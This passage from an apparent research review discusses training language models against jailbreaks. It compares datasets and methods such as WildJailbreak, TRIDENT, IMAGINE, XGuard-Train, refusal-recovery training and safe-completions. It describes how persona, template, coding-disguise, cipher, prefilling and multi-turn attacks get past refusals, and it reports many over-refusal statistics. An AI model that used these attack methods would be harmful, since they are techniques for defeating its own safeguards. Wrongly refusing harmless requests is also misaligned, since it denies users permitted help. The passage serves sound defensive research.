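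More than half of the prompts never drew a harmful answer from the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who trained it on WildJailbreak without checking for these prompts would spend much of the effort on attacks it already resisted.

Training on harmful prompts alone again made the models refuse too much. For the larger model, attack success on WildJailbreak's test fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but refusals of harmless attack-form prompts rose from 20–22% to 74–84% on two test sets. For the smaller model, these refusals rose from 14–22% to 90–94%. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in attack form reduced refusals to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, but attack success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

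Those refusal rates are still far above the 1.6% in the Llama 2 experiment. The two Llama 3 models refused many of these prompts before the new training began, and each was trained on only about 1,200 harmless examples. The researchers also added no general data, which may explain why over-refusal was visible on plain prompts this time. When the larger model was trained only on harmful prompts, its refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. Plain tests can therefore sometimes detect over-refusal, but they again showed a smaller increase than the tests in attack form.

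Gupta and colleagues argue that plain harmless prompts would be a poor substitute in the mixture because they don't resemble the prompts that the model wrongly refuses. When they trained the larger model on plain harmless prompts alone, its refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless attack-form prompts rose from 22.4% to 32.4%. They did not combine plain harmless prompts with harmful attack prompts, so neither study has tested the substitution directly.

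The choice of attack prompts also affected the balance between complying with attacks and refusing harmless prompts. With harmless examples mixed in, training the larger model on the hardest half of the attack prompts resulted in an attack success rate of 5.1%, compared with 7.9% for a random half. But the model trained on the hardest half also refused 49.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that look like attacks, compared with 30.0% for the model trained on a random half.

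### What a score on WildJailbreak means

WildJailbreak's own test is easier for a model trained on the dataset than held-out attacks would be, because the test's disguises come from the same 500 clusters of tactics and the same rewriting method as the training data. Its harmful requests come from HarmBench and don't overlap with the training requests. The 1.7% attack success rate therefore shows that the model can refuse new harmful requests in familiar kinds of disguise. The "Do Anything Now" test also used HarmBench requests, but with disguises from a different source, and 14.0% of those attacks succeeded. Even that test may not be fully independent, because users could have pasted similar templates into the chat logs that supplied the tactics.

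Later studies often use the test to compare models, but not always the same part of it. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a sample of 250 prompts as one of several attack tests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak but takes its harmless prompts from five other datasets. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the harmless attack-form prompts alongside XSTest to measure over-refusal. Interpreting these scores requires knowing whether a model has trained on WildJailbreak, whose training data has been available since 2024.

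WildJailbreak's synthetic prompts also don't fully resemble those of real users and may carry the style of the models that wrote them, as *WildTeaming at Scale* acknowledges. Because the team collected tactics only from single-turn conversations, the dataset doesn't cover attacks that develop over several messages.

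## Does the protection carry over to attacks that were not in the data?

WildJailbreak's 500 clusters of tactics give about 21 trillion combinations of six, so a safety dataset can contain only a tiny sample of the attacks a model may face. Attackers also invent new tactics, and if developers wait for each one to appear before training against it, the model is exposed in the meantime. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, call this being "one step slower" and ask whether developers can simulate attacks before they appear.

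### What counts as an unseen attack

A test prompt can differ from the training data in several ways. It may make a new harmful request with a familiar tactic, combine familiar tactics in a new way, use a tactic that never appeared in training, or come in a different format, such as a document or a long conversation. Good results on new requests are only weak evidence of protection against new tactics, as WildJailbreak's results against the "Do Anything Now" attacks showed.

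Many researchers compromise by taking their test prompts from a different source than their training prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* makes between 830 and 1,330 training examples by adding role-play, extra text or long lists of harmless requests to HarmBench prompts. It tests the models on two other collections, one of them made up of human-annotated attacks, and measures over-refusal on two more. A model can't succeed on such a test by learning the style of one dataset. But the other collections may well contain role-play too, so the test doesn't isolate unfamiliar kinds of attack.

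### Broader topics and more varied wording

One way to widen coverage is to write harmful requests on more topics. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) started from an existing taxonomy with six broad categories of harm and 32 subcategories, and used a language model to divide these into 320 narrower topics. A model with little safety training wrote articles and posts on each topic, which added details that the taxonomy doesn't list. Another model turned these texts into nine types of prompt, from direct questions to role-play, and rewrote the prompts over several rounds to make them more varied. This produced 51,000 prompts with answers, covering more than 1,500 topics.

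Kumar and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the data, so the paper has no evidence about whether such training improves safety or affects over-refusal. They used the prompts only to attack existing models. Their 100% success rate against GPT-4o means that at least one prompt worked in every subcategory, not that every prompt worked. Across the 279 narrower topics they tested, at least one prompt worked against GPT-4o on 63% and against Llama-3-8B on 21%.

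In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) did train models on their data, and tried to vary wording, intent and tactic separately. They began with 14 categories of harm. A model without safety restrictions generated scenarios for each category, then characters for each scenario, then further characters connected to the first ones. It wrote harmful requests in each character's voice, so vocabulary and aims varied between characters. A classifier removed requests it classified as harmless, and a similarity check removed near-copies. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers, which point out the harm and offer constructive guidance. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples.

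To check how evenly the requests covered different intents, the team sorted them into 100 kinds and calculated the entropy of the distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of requests of kind i. H would be 6.64 if all 100 kinds were equally common, and it falls as a few kinds make up more of the requests. H was 6.21 for TRIDENT-Core, equivalent to about 74 equally common kinds, and 5.49 for the WildJailbreak data, equivalent to about 45.

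Varied wording in the training data seems to strengthen the protection. The team trained separate copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 3,000 examples from TRIDENT-Core and on two less varied sets of the same size. One of these used simpler vocabulary, and the other contained requests that closely resembled one another. Averaged over seven tests, attacks succeeded 27% of the time without safety training, 19% with either of the less varied sets, and 12% with the more varied set. Requests that resemble one another probably cover fewer topics too, so the set with simpler vocabulary is the better test of the effect of wording.

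To test whether protection carries over to other types of intent, the team compared a model trained on two of the 14 categories with one trained on all of them. The first model did somewhat better on its own two categories and worse on the others, though it was still safer there than the model without safety training. Its two categories, violent and non-violent crime, are very broad, so protection from a narrower pair might have carried over less well.

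### More kinds of disguise

A second dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, adds disguised requests and has 18,773 examples. The team applied six published attack methods to each request. These methods range from encoding to role-play, and some combine several tactics. The team then picked one of the six versions at random and used it in place of the original if it succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B.

The experiment on tactics is the most informative about held-out attacks, because two of the models were trained on only one attack method each. One was trained on simple rewordings of the request, and the other on layered rewrites that combine several changes. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge model gave the highest harm score, so partly harmful answers don't count.

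| Safety training | Rewording attacks | Persona attacks | "Do Anything Now" attacks | JailbreakV attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 44 | 49 | 45 |
| Rewording only | 12 | 49 | 30 | 28 |
| Layered rewriting only | 20 | 36 | 26 | 24 |
| All six methods | 3 | 9 | 20 | 19 |

Training on rewording alone gave no protection against persona attacks, in which the model takes on a character. Training on layered rewriting halved the success of rewording attacks but had much less effect on persona attacks. The model trained on all six methods did best everywhere, but its training data included both rewording and persona attacks. The last two columns test that model more fairly because their attacks come from separate collections, although these probably contain some role-play too. About a fifth of the attacks in those columns still drew an extremely harmful answer.

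The paper's best-known result is a 20% relative reduction in attack success rate compared with WildJailbreak, the best competing dataset. A simple average of the seven published rates falls from 10.4% with WildJailbreak to 7.3% with TRIDENT-Edge, or about three percentage points. The comparison also favours TRIDENT-Edge, since two of the seven tests use attack methods from its training data and another consists of its own prompts. On JailbreakV, the two datasets were about equal. Gemma-7B had an attack success rate of 24% after training on TRIDENT-Edge and 26% after WildJailbreak, while Mistral-7B's rates were 26% and 24%.

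Wu and colleagues did not report an over-refusal rate. They used only the harmful part of each test, and each training set in the comparison consisted of 3,000 harmful prompts. The WildJailbreak baseline therefore lacked the harmless prompts that kept over-refusal low in the original study. Answers did become more helpful after training, but the base model had often repeated the question or written something unrelated.

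### Filling gaps in the embedding space

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts lying close together. Liu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of public safety datasets and real attack prompts, and found that the two groups occupied largely different regions. Their method, IMAGINE, generates attack-like text to cover more of the space.

The team first trained a model to rewrite plain harmful requests in a less obvious form, using 600 pairs of examples. They then trained six further versions of this rewriter, one after another, with an objective in three parts. One part keeps the new text on the topic of the original request without copying it. Another keeps its embedding closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. The last part compares each new batch with every earlier batch:

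$$L_{\text{con}} = (\text{average distance within the new batch}) - (\text{average distance to the earlier batch})$$

Training minimizes this quantity, which pulls the new examples together and pushes them away from the old ones. Each round should therefore cover a different region. The team stopped at six rounds because more rounds brought little improvement.

To test the data, they used it to preference-tune chat models that already had some safety training. They then ran five automated attacks, none of which had been used to create the training data. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the three attacks that worked best on the original models. Anthropic-HH is a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers.

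| Training data | Llama 3.1: GPTFuzzer | Llama 3.1: TAP | Llama 3.1: ReNeLLM | Qwen2.5: GPTFuzzer | Qwen2.5: TAP | Qwen2.5: ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 76 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| Anthropic-HH | 34 | 12 | 30 | 100 | 16 | 100 |
| Anthropic-HH and simple rewrites | 34 | 14 | 46 | 94 | 18 | 100 |
| Anthropic-HH and IMAGINE | 6 | 2 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| IMAGINE alone | 4 | 0 | 78 | 90 | 8 | 92 |

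The simple rewrites add as much new data as IMAGINE does, so they control for the amount of data. They barely helped against GPTFuzzer, while the IMAGINE data cut GPTFuzzer's success rate on Qwen2.5 from 100% to 10%. All the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 prompts per attack, but this difference is too large to be chance.

The results against ReNeLLM are much weaker. On Llama 3.1, ordinary preference data protected the model far better than IMAGINE alone, and on Qwen2.5 nothing worked well. On a smaller Llama 3.2 model, adding IMAGINE to Anthropic-HH raised ReNeLLM's success rate from 56% to 72%. This is surprising because Liu and colleagues cite ReNeLLM as an example of the kind of attack they set out to imitate. Training a model on text that is close to real attacks in an embedding space evidently doesn't always help it resist them.

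The synthetic prompts were weak attacks, succeeding only 10% of the time against the original Llama 3.1 and 20% of the time against Qwen2.5. Training prompts therefore don't have to be effective attacks to be useful, which casts some doubt on TRIDENT's practice of keeping only the disguises that worked.

These test attacks were held out in the sense that other programs had produced the training data. Some of them still resembled IMAGINE, which also sets harmful requests in innocent scenarios. The team checked for side effects with MMLU, which doesn't measure over-refusal.

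### Do new attacks reuse old skills?

Attacks that look new may mostly recombine a limited set of familiar techniques, such as setting up a fiction or claiming a good purpose. If so, a dataset needs to cover the techniques rather than every attack that uses them. The TRIDENT results fit this idea fairly well. Training on layered rewriting, which includes changes of wording, helped against rewording attacks. Simple rewording has little in common with role-play, and training on it didn't help against role-play attacks.

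*CHASE* (2026) offers more direct support. It uses reinforcement learning to teach an attacking model to rewrite harmful requests without templates, and trains the defending model on the results. The paper reports that this protected the defending model against other kinds of attack better than training on fixed templates did. It attributes this to the attacker settling on a few basic ways of framing a request that also dominate published attacks. It also notes that earlier work on adversarial training usually trained and tested on the same family of attacks.

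If that explanation is right, however, the test attacks were only superficially new. The result then supports the view that protection carries over to new combinations of the same moves, but it can't show what would happen with a move the attacker never discovered. On XSTest, the trained model also wrongly refused some harmless requests, mainly ones involving fiction, role-play or games. The paper presents these refusals as a tradeoff for the protection, since attackers use those framings most.

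In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) trained Llama 3 to refuse three of nine variants of one attack, and most of the other six became more effective. They suggest that the model had learned surface patterns and not the underlying idea. If so, training on some attacks can fail to protect a model even against closely related ones.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) takes a different approach and shows the strongest transfer in recent tests. It selects and rescales a small number of attention heads, the components that control how a model combines information from different parts of a text. The researchers trained it separately on three types of harmful example.

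| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected, average (%) | Over-refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4 | 10.3 |
| Human-written attacks only | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Computer-optimised attacks only | 97.2 | 11.4 |
| All three | 96.6 | 10.1 |

Variety in the training data made almost no difference here. This seems to contradict the WildJailbreak experiment, in which training on plain examples left the model vulnerable to disguised requests. The difference may arise because rescaling a few heads strengthens a general tendency to refuse that the model already has, whereas fine-tuning a base model has to create that tendency from the examples. The rejection rates are averages over several attacks, so they could hide a weakness against one of them. Still, the result suggests that poor transfer comes partly from the training method and not only from gaps in the data.

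### Harm inside a document

The studies so far mostly hide a harmful request in a short prompt. *Cross-Task Defense* instead pairs harmful documents with routine tasks, and tests whether a model that learns to refuse one such task will refuse others. The team fine-tuned two early Llama models on 20,000 ordinary examples and between 10 and 2,000 refusals. Each model learned to refuse harmful documents in only one of five tasks: summarising, translating, judging sentiment, correcting letter case or predicting the next sentence. The team then tested it on the other four.

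The protection carried over only in part. After training on 500 examples of refusing to summarise harmful documents, Llama 2 still processed 38.0% of harmful documents in the other tasks. When the 500 refusals came from any other single task, it processed between 54.3% and 62.3%. More examples didn't help, and the rate was 46.3% after 2,000 refusals to summarise. The paper recommends starting with summarisation because earlier work had found it the easiest task to misuse. For the older Llama 1, however, summarisation was the best choice only with 2,000 examples.

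Spreading the same number of refusals over all five tasks worked better on the hardest one, correcting letter case. With 500 refusals, the share of harmful documents that Llama 2 processed in that task fell from 75% to 30%, and it still summarised 96% of harmless news articles, compared with 97% before. Llama 1 improved more on the harmful documents, from 74% to 20%, but its over-refusal became much worse, with the share of harmless news articles it summarised falling from 82% to 29%.

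This is one of the few studies here that both keep some test material out of the training data and measure over-refusal. The tasks in the single-task experiment were new to the model, but the test documents were less new because they came from the same earlier project as some of the training documents. None of the documents hid their harmful content, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would handle a long document with one harmful passage in it.

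### Harm spread over several turns

To resist a multi-turn attack, a model has to judge the conversation as a whole. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built the XGuard-Train training set for this. They took 10,000 plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak and used an automated attacker, also named X-Teaming, to turn them into 30,000 conversations of about five turns each. Where an attack had succeeded, they replaced the harmful answer with a refusal. This trains the model to refuse late in a conversation, even after it has gone along with the earlier turns.

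The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on general data alone, general data plus 14,000 of these conversations, and general data plus SafeMTData, a much smaller set from the developers of another multi-turn attack, ActorAttack. This is a good test because each dataset comes with its own attack, and the other attack is held out. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Safety data added | Llama: X-Teaming | Llama: ActorAttack | Qwen: X-Teaming | Qwen: ActorAttack |
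|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 44.0 | 79.2 | 21.4 |
| SafeMTData | 49.1 or 93.7 | 8.9 | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| XGuard-Train | 22.6 or 52.2 | 18.9 | 40.9 | 18.2 |

Two cells have two figures because the paper's text and its table disagree. According to a note to the table, the higher figures come from a stronger version of the attack, with more plans, more retries and longer conversations. The lower ones probably come from the standard version. If so, only the lower figures can be compared with the 80.5% for the model without safety data, and the stronger attack still succeeded against the best-trained Llama model about half the time.

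Each dataset worked best against its own attack. SafeMTData gave Qwen almost no protection against X-Teaming, although it more than halved the success of ActorAttack. XGuard-Train carried over better on Llama, where it cut ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%, but on Qwen it cut the rate by only about three points. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to XGuard-Train's more varied conversations. That is plausible, but XGuard-Train is also about 20 times larger, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and size.

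Training on the conversations in XGuard-Train did little to protect against attacks in a single message. On the attack prompts in WildGuard's test, it lowered the attack success rate against Llama from 25.8% to 23.7% and raised the rate against Qwen from 27.3% to 28.8%. A developer would therefore need training data for both kinds of attack. The main results list an XSTest score among the attack success rates but give no separate rate for refusals of harmless requests.

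Newer multi-turn data includes images. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) introduces MINT-Safe, which has 11,270 conversations with several images each, plus 500 examples that teach refusal. Several models generated the conversations together and checked one another's output. The scenarios came from the training portions of three existing safety datasets, so the harmful goals are mostly familiar even though the format is new.

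Judging multi-turn safety is also harder than judging single answers. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) split 4,053 test conversations into 19,318 separate turns and counted a conversation as unsafe if any turn was unsafe. The judge model was given only the current request and its answer, so it could miss a conversation in which each answer looks harmless but the answers together are harmful, which is what makes these attacks difficult.

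Tests of over-refusal still use single messages, even though attacks can now take several turns. *Beyond Routine Compliance* measures over-refusal on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other and uses X-Teaming as its multi-turn test, adds harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that are written to look like attacks. A model that had learned to refuse requests in any long conversation on a sensitive subject, such as a novelist's questions about a crime, could still score well on these tests.

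## What answer should an attack prompt be paired with?

The experiments so far mostly varied the prompts, but developers also have to choose the target answers. Most of the datasets above pair every harmful prompt with a refusal that begins in the first few words. The table outlines one training example for this approach and one for each of three alternatives.

| Target answer | What the model is given | What it learns to write |
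|---|---|---|
| Refusal at the start | A harmful prompt | A refusal from the first word |
| Refusal at any point | A harmful prompt and the first part of a harmful answer | A refusal that breaks off the harmful answer |
| Safe, partly helpful answer | A prompt that could have a harmless or harmful purpose | General information without the dangerous details, or a refusal with a reason and alternatives |
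| The model's own answer | An attack prompt | The answer the same model gave to the plain request |

### A refusal at the start

A model trained only on refusals of the first kind can remain almost as likely to continue a harmful answer as it was before the training. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-1.1-7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

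Opening an answer with a refusal such as "I apologize, but I cannot" has a large effect on the rest of it. Qi and colleagues started each answer with those words in the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training. Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows such an apology. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making these openings likely.

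The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x shows why this is a shortcut:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid x, h_1)$$

Here h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer, h₂ the second, and so on. Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers, and found that the probabilities differed far more in the first few tokens than later.

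Standard training gives a model little reason to refuse once it has started to comply with a harmful request. People who write target answers don't write ones that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model soon opens almost all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it gets almost no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

The protection therefore fails if an attacker can get the model past its opening. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Many automated attacks don't need to supply the opening themselves, because they search for a prompt that makes a compliant one likely.

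Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that much of the protection depends on the opening tokens. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated this with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on later changes, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

Later models showed the same pattern. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) counted where refusals appeared in answers to 800 attack prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. Deciding this early is a particular problem with complex attack instructions, because the harm may become clear only partway through the answer. In an attack disguised as a programming task, for example, the model may have to complete part of the code before the harmful request is recognisable, which is too late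 if it decides whether to refuse in the first five tokens.

### A refusal at any point

One remedy is to train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this by adding *safety recovery examples* to the training objective. Each example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. In half of the cases k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. In the other half k is a random number from 1 to 100, and the resulting text is incoherent because it switches to a refusal in the middle of a sentence. Human writers and the model would probably not produce such text on their own.

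After this training, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when testers supplied five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when they supplied 40. The examples helped less against GCG, an automated search for text to add to a prompt, whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same harmful requests. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval uses ordinary requests, so it gives little evidence of how the model handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

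*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* takes the idea further in a method called Decoupled Refusal Training. The team used 3,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the refusals, and a version of Llama 3 that the team had deliberately made unsafe wrote the harmful answers. The team also added 60,000 general examples. For the safety examples, the loss has two parts:

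$$L(\theta) = -\,\text{average}\left[\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\right]$$

The first part is much like the objective for safety recovery examples. It cuts the harmful answer at one random position and trains the model to write the full refusal from there. The second part trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next word at every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer provides 200 training examples of stopping, compared with one in the first part. Neither part trains the model to write the harmful tokens, which serve only as context.

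The team trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with each part separately and with both together. The table shows the percentage of attacks that people judged successful.

| Attack | Refusal at the start only | Random cut added | "Sorry" at every position added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in a coding task | 86.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 76.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
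| Human-written templates | 41.0 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Cipher | 51.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request posed as text to continue | 95.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AutoDAN (automated search) | 74.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 70.6 | 47.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |

The random cut worked well against attacks that get the model to continue a text, but it did nothing against the coding attack or PAIR. Most of the improvement came from practising the refusal at every position. The team also used the same safe and harmful answers for preference tuning, which did not help against the coding attack, so the harmful answers alone don't explain the improvement.

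The team got these results without rewriting the training requests as attack prompts. In the WildJailbreak experiment, by contrast, training on plain examples left the model vulnerable to disguised requests. The two tests used different models and attacks, but they suggest that a better target answer can make up for some of the disguises missing from the data. If the model can recognise harm in its own answer, it depends less on having seen the disguise before.

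A refusal is of little use if the model has already given away the dangerous part. The team therefore repeated the evaluation with a stricter standard that counted any harmful step as a failure. The results barely changed, so the model almost always refused before it reached the harmful content.

The method greatly increases over-refusal. On XSTest, the refusal rate rose from 18.8% with ordinary safety training to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data reduced it to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The 18.0% figure is probably too low, because the remaining test prompts came from the same small collection as the added ones. If all 200 added prompts were harmless, only 50 harmless prompts were left for testing.

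The order of training examples can also affect how far into an answer the protection extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference tuning with a version that presents the examples in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed unsafe text at every token position in the answer. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard tuning and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged version also better resisted attacks that supply the beginning of the answer.

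A model's internal states may contain signs of harm late in an answer even when the model doesn't act on them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these states partway through harmful answers. At ordinary answer tokens, they gave only a weak sign of harm. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn made the sign much clearer, and it grew stronger as the harmful answer got longer. This supports training for late refusals, since the model may only have to learn to use information already present in its internal states.

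### A safe and partly helpful answer

Refusal training teaches a model to either comply fully or give no help, which works badly for *dual-use* requests, those that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained with refusals. When asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks in two wordings, o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. An attacker can exploit this by finding the more innocent wording.

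The OpenAI team proposed judging the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Its method, *safe-completions*, begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples that include written reasoning about the safety policy. In these examples, the model answers a harmless request directly. If part of the information would be dangerous, it gives high-level guidance without the operational details. If no part of the request can be met safely, it declines, briefly explains why and offers alternatives.

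Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own answers. One reward model rates safety s from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of the policy. Another rates helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0, and making it more helpful can't raise that. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safe next steps might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the other two. A well-explained refusal can also earn a high reward, because helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

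OpenAI changed its written policy to match. Under the old rules, a model had to refuse a prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Under the new rules, the decision depends mainly on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but not explain how to carry one out. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even information that would otherwise be allowed.

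To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the kind of safety training. They compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use prompts than the refusal version and did about as well on harmless and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although the team suggests the additional failures were probably less severe.

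Among safe answers to malicious prompts, the average helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. Human reviews are better evidence that the answers were more useful. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version's answer more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version.

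The failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, gave fewer unsafe answers than o3. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is more capable than o3 and differs from it in many other ways, so safe-completions may not explain the whole difference. The controlled pair showed a similar shift towards milder failures on the broader set of prompts. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the work, suggests that the training makes models more cautious about unsafe content even when they comply.

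OpenAI later used safe-completions in every GPT-5 model, including the faster ones that don't reason before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits the method with significant improvements over GPT-4o on requests for illegal advice in realistic, multi-turn conversations. However, the same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

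There is much less evidence that safe-completions help against attack prompts. The system card reports how often answers were safe when testers combined harmful requests with known attacks.

| Type of request | o3 (%) | GPT-5, reasoning (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5, fast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Violence | 99.2 | 99.9 | 95.5 | 94.8 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
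| Sexual content | 99.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 96.7 |

OpenAI describes both new models as roughly level with their predecessors. The predecessors already scored too high for this test to show a large improvement. The main demonstrated benefit is on ambiguous requests, which matters here because many attacks disguise a harmful request as an ambiguous one.

Partial answers also create a risk that refusals avoid. An attacker could ask for several pieces of general information that are each safe and then combine them. A reward that scores one answer at a time may miss this. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but makes the refusals more useful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

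### The model's own answer to the plain request

A safety-trained model usually refuses a plain harmful request, so its own refusal can serve as the target answer for a disguised version of the same request. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues use this idea to train Google's Gemma and Gemini models to respond to an attack prompt as if the disguise weren't there.

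Each model responded to every HarmBench request both in plain form and disguised as an attack prompt, and the team kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain request and answered the attack prompt. Because some models refused more readily than others to begin with, the number of training examples varied from 830 to 1,330. The filter ensures that the target answer is safe and that the model currently fails on each attack prompt, unlike many of the WildJailbreak prompts in the Gupta study.

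The simplest way to use these pairs is output-level training, which the paper calls bias-augmented consistency training. It is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the attack prompt as the input and the model's refusal of the plain request as the target answer.

Activation-level training instead works on the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads the prompt. It has no target answer at all. Its loss is the squared distance between the model's internal states for the two prompts:

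$$L_{\text{act}}(\theta) = \underset{t,\,l}{\text{average}}\; \left\lVert v_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{attack}}) - v_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here v is the list of numbers at token t and layer l, θ is the weights during training, and θ₀ is the fixed original weights. The two prompts have different lengths, so the comparison covers only the tokens they share at the end. The team first tried to match all the tokens, but this made the model's behaviour unstable.

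An earlier experiment indicated that this might work. The team gave a small Gemma model questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced the model's internal states with those it had when given the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

The paper compares both methods with two alternatives. One uses refusals written by the previous generation of models, as a developer might when reusing an old dataset. The other uses preference tuning, with the model's answer to the plain request preferred over its answer to the attack prompt. In the table, the attacks use requests from the ClearHarm test set, and the harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak and are in attack form. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

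| Training | Gemini 2.5 Flash: attacks answered | Gemini 2.5 Flash: harmless prompts refused | Gemma 3 27B: attacks answered | Gemma 3 27B: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.8 | 1.9 | 76.4 | 2.9 |
| Output-level | 2.9 | 26.9 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Activation-level | 52.2 | 4.8 | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 30.1 |
| Preference tuning | 3.5 | 36.2 | 5.6 | 23.8 |

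Output-level training stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemini but made it refuse more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. Activation-level training had little effect on over-refusal in this test, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. It did better on a second set of human-annotated attacks, where it reduced Gemini's attack success rate from 47.2% to 24.0%, while output-level training reduced it to 8.4%. Combining the two methods gave about the same results as output-level training alone.

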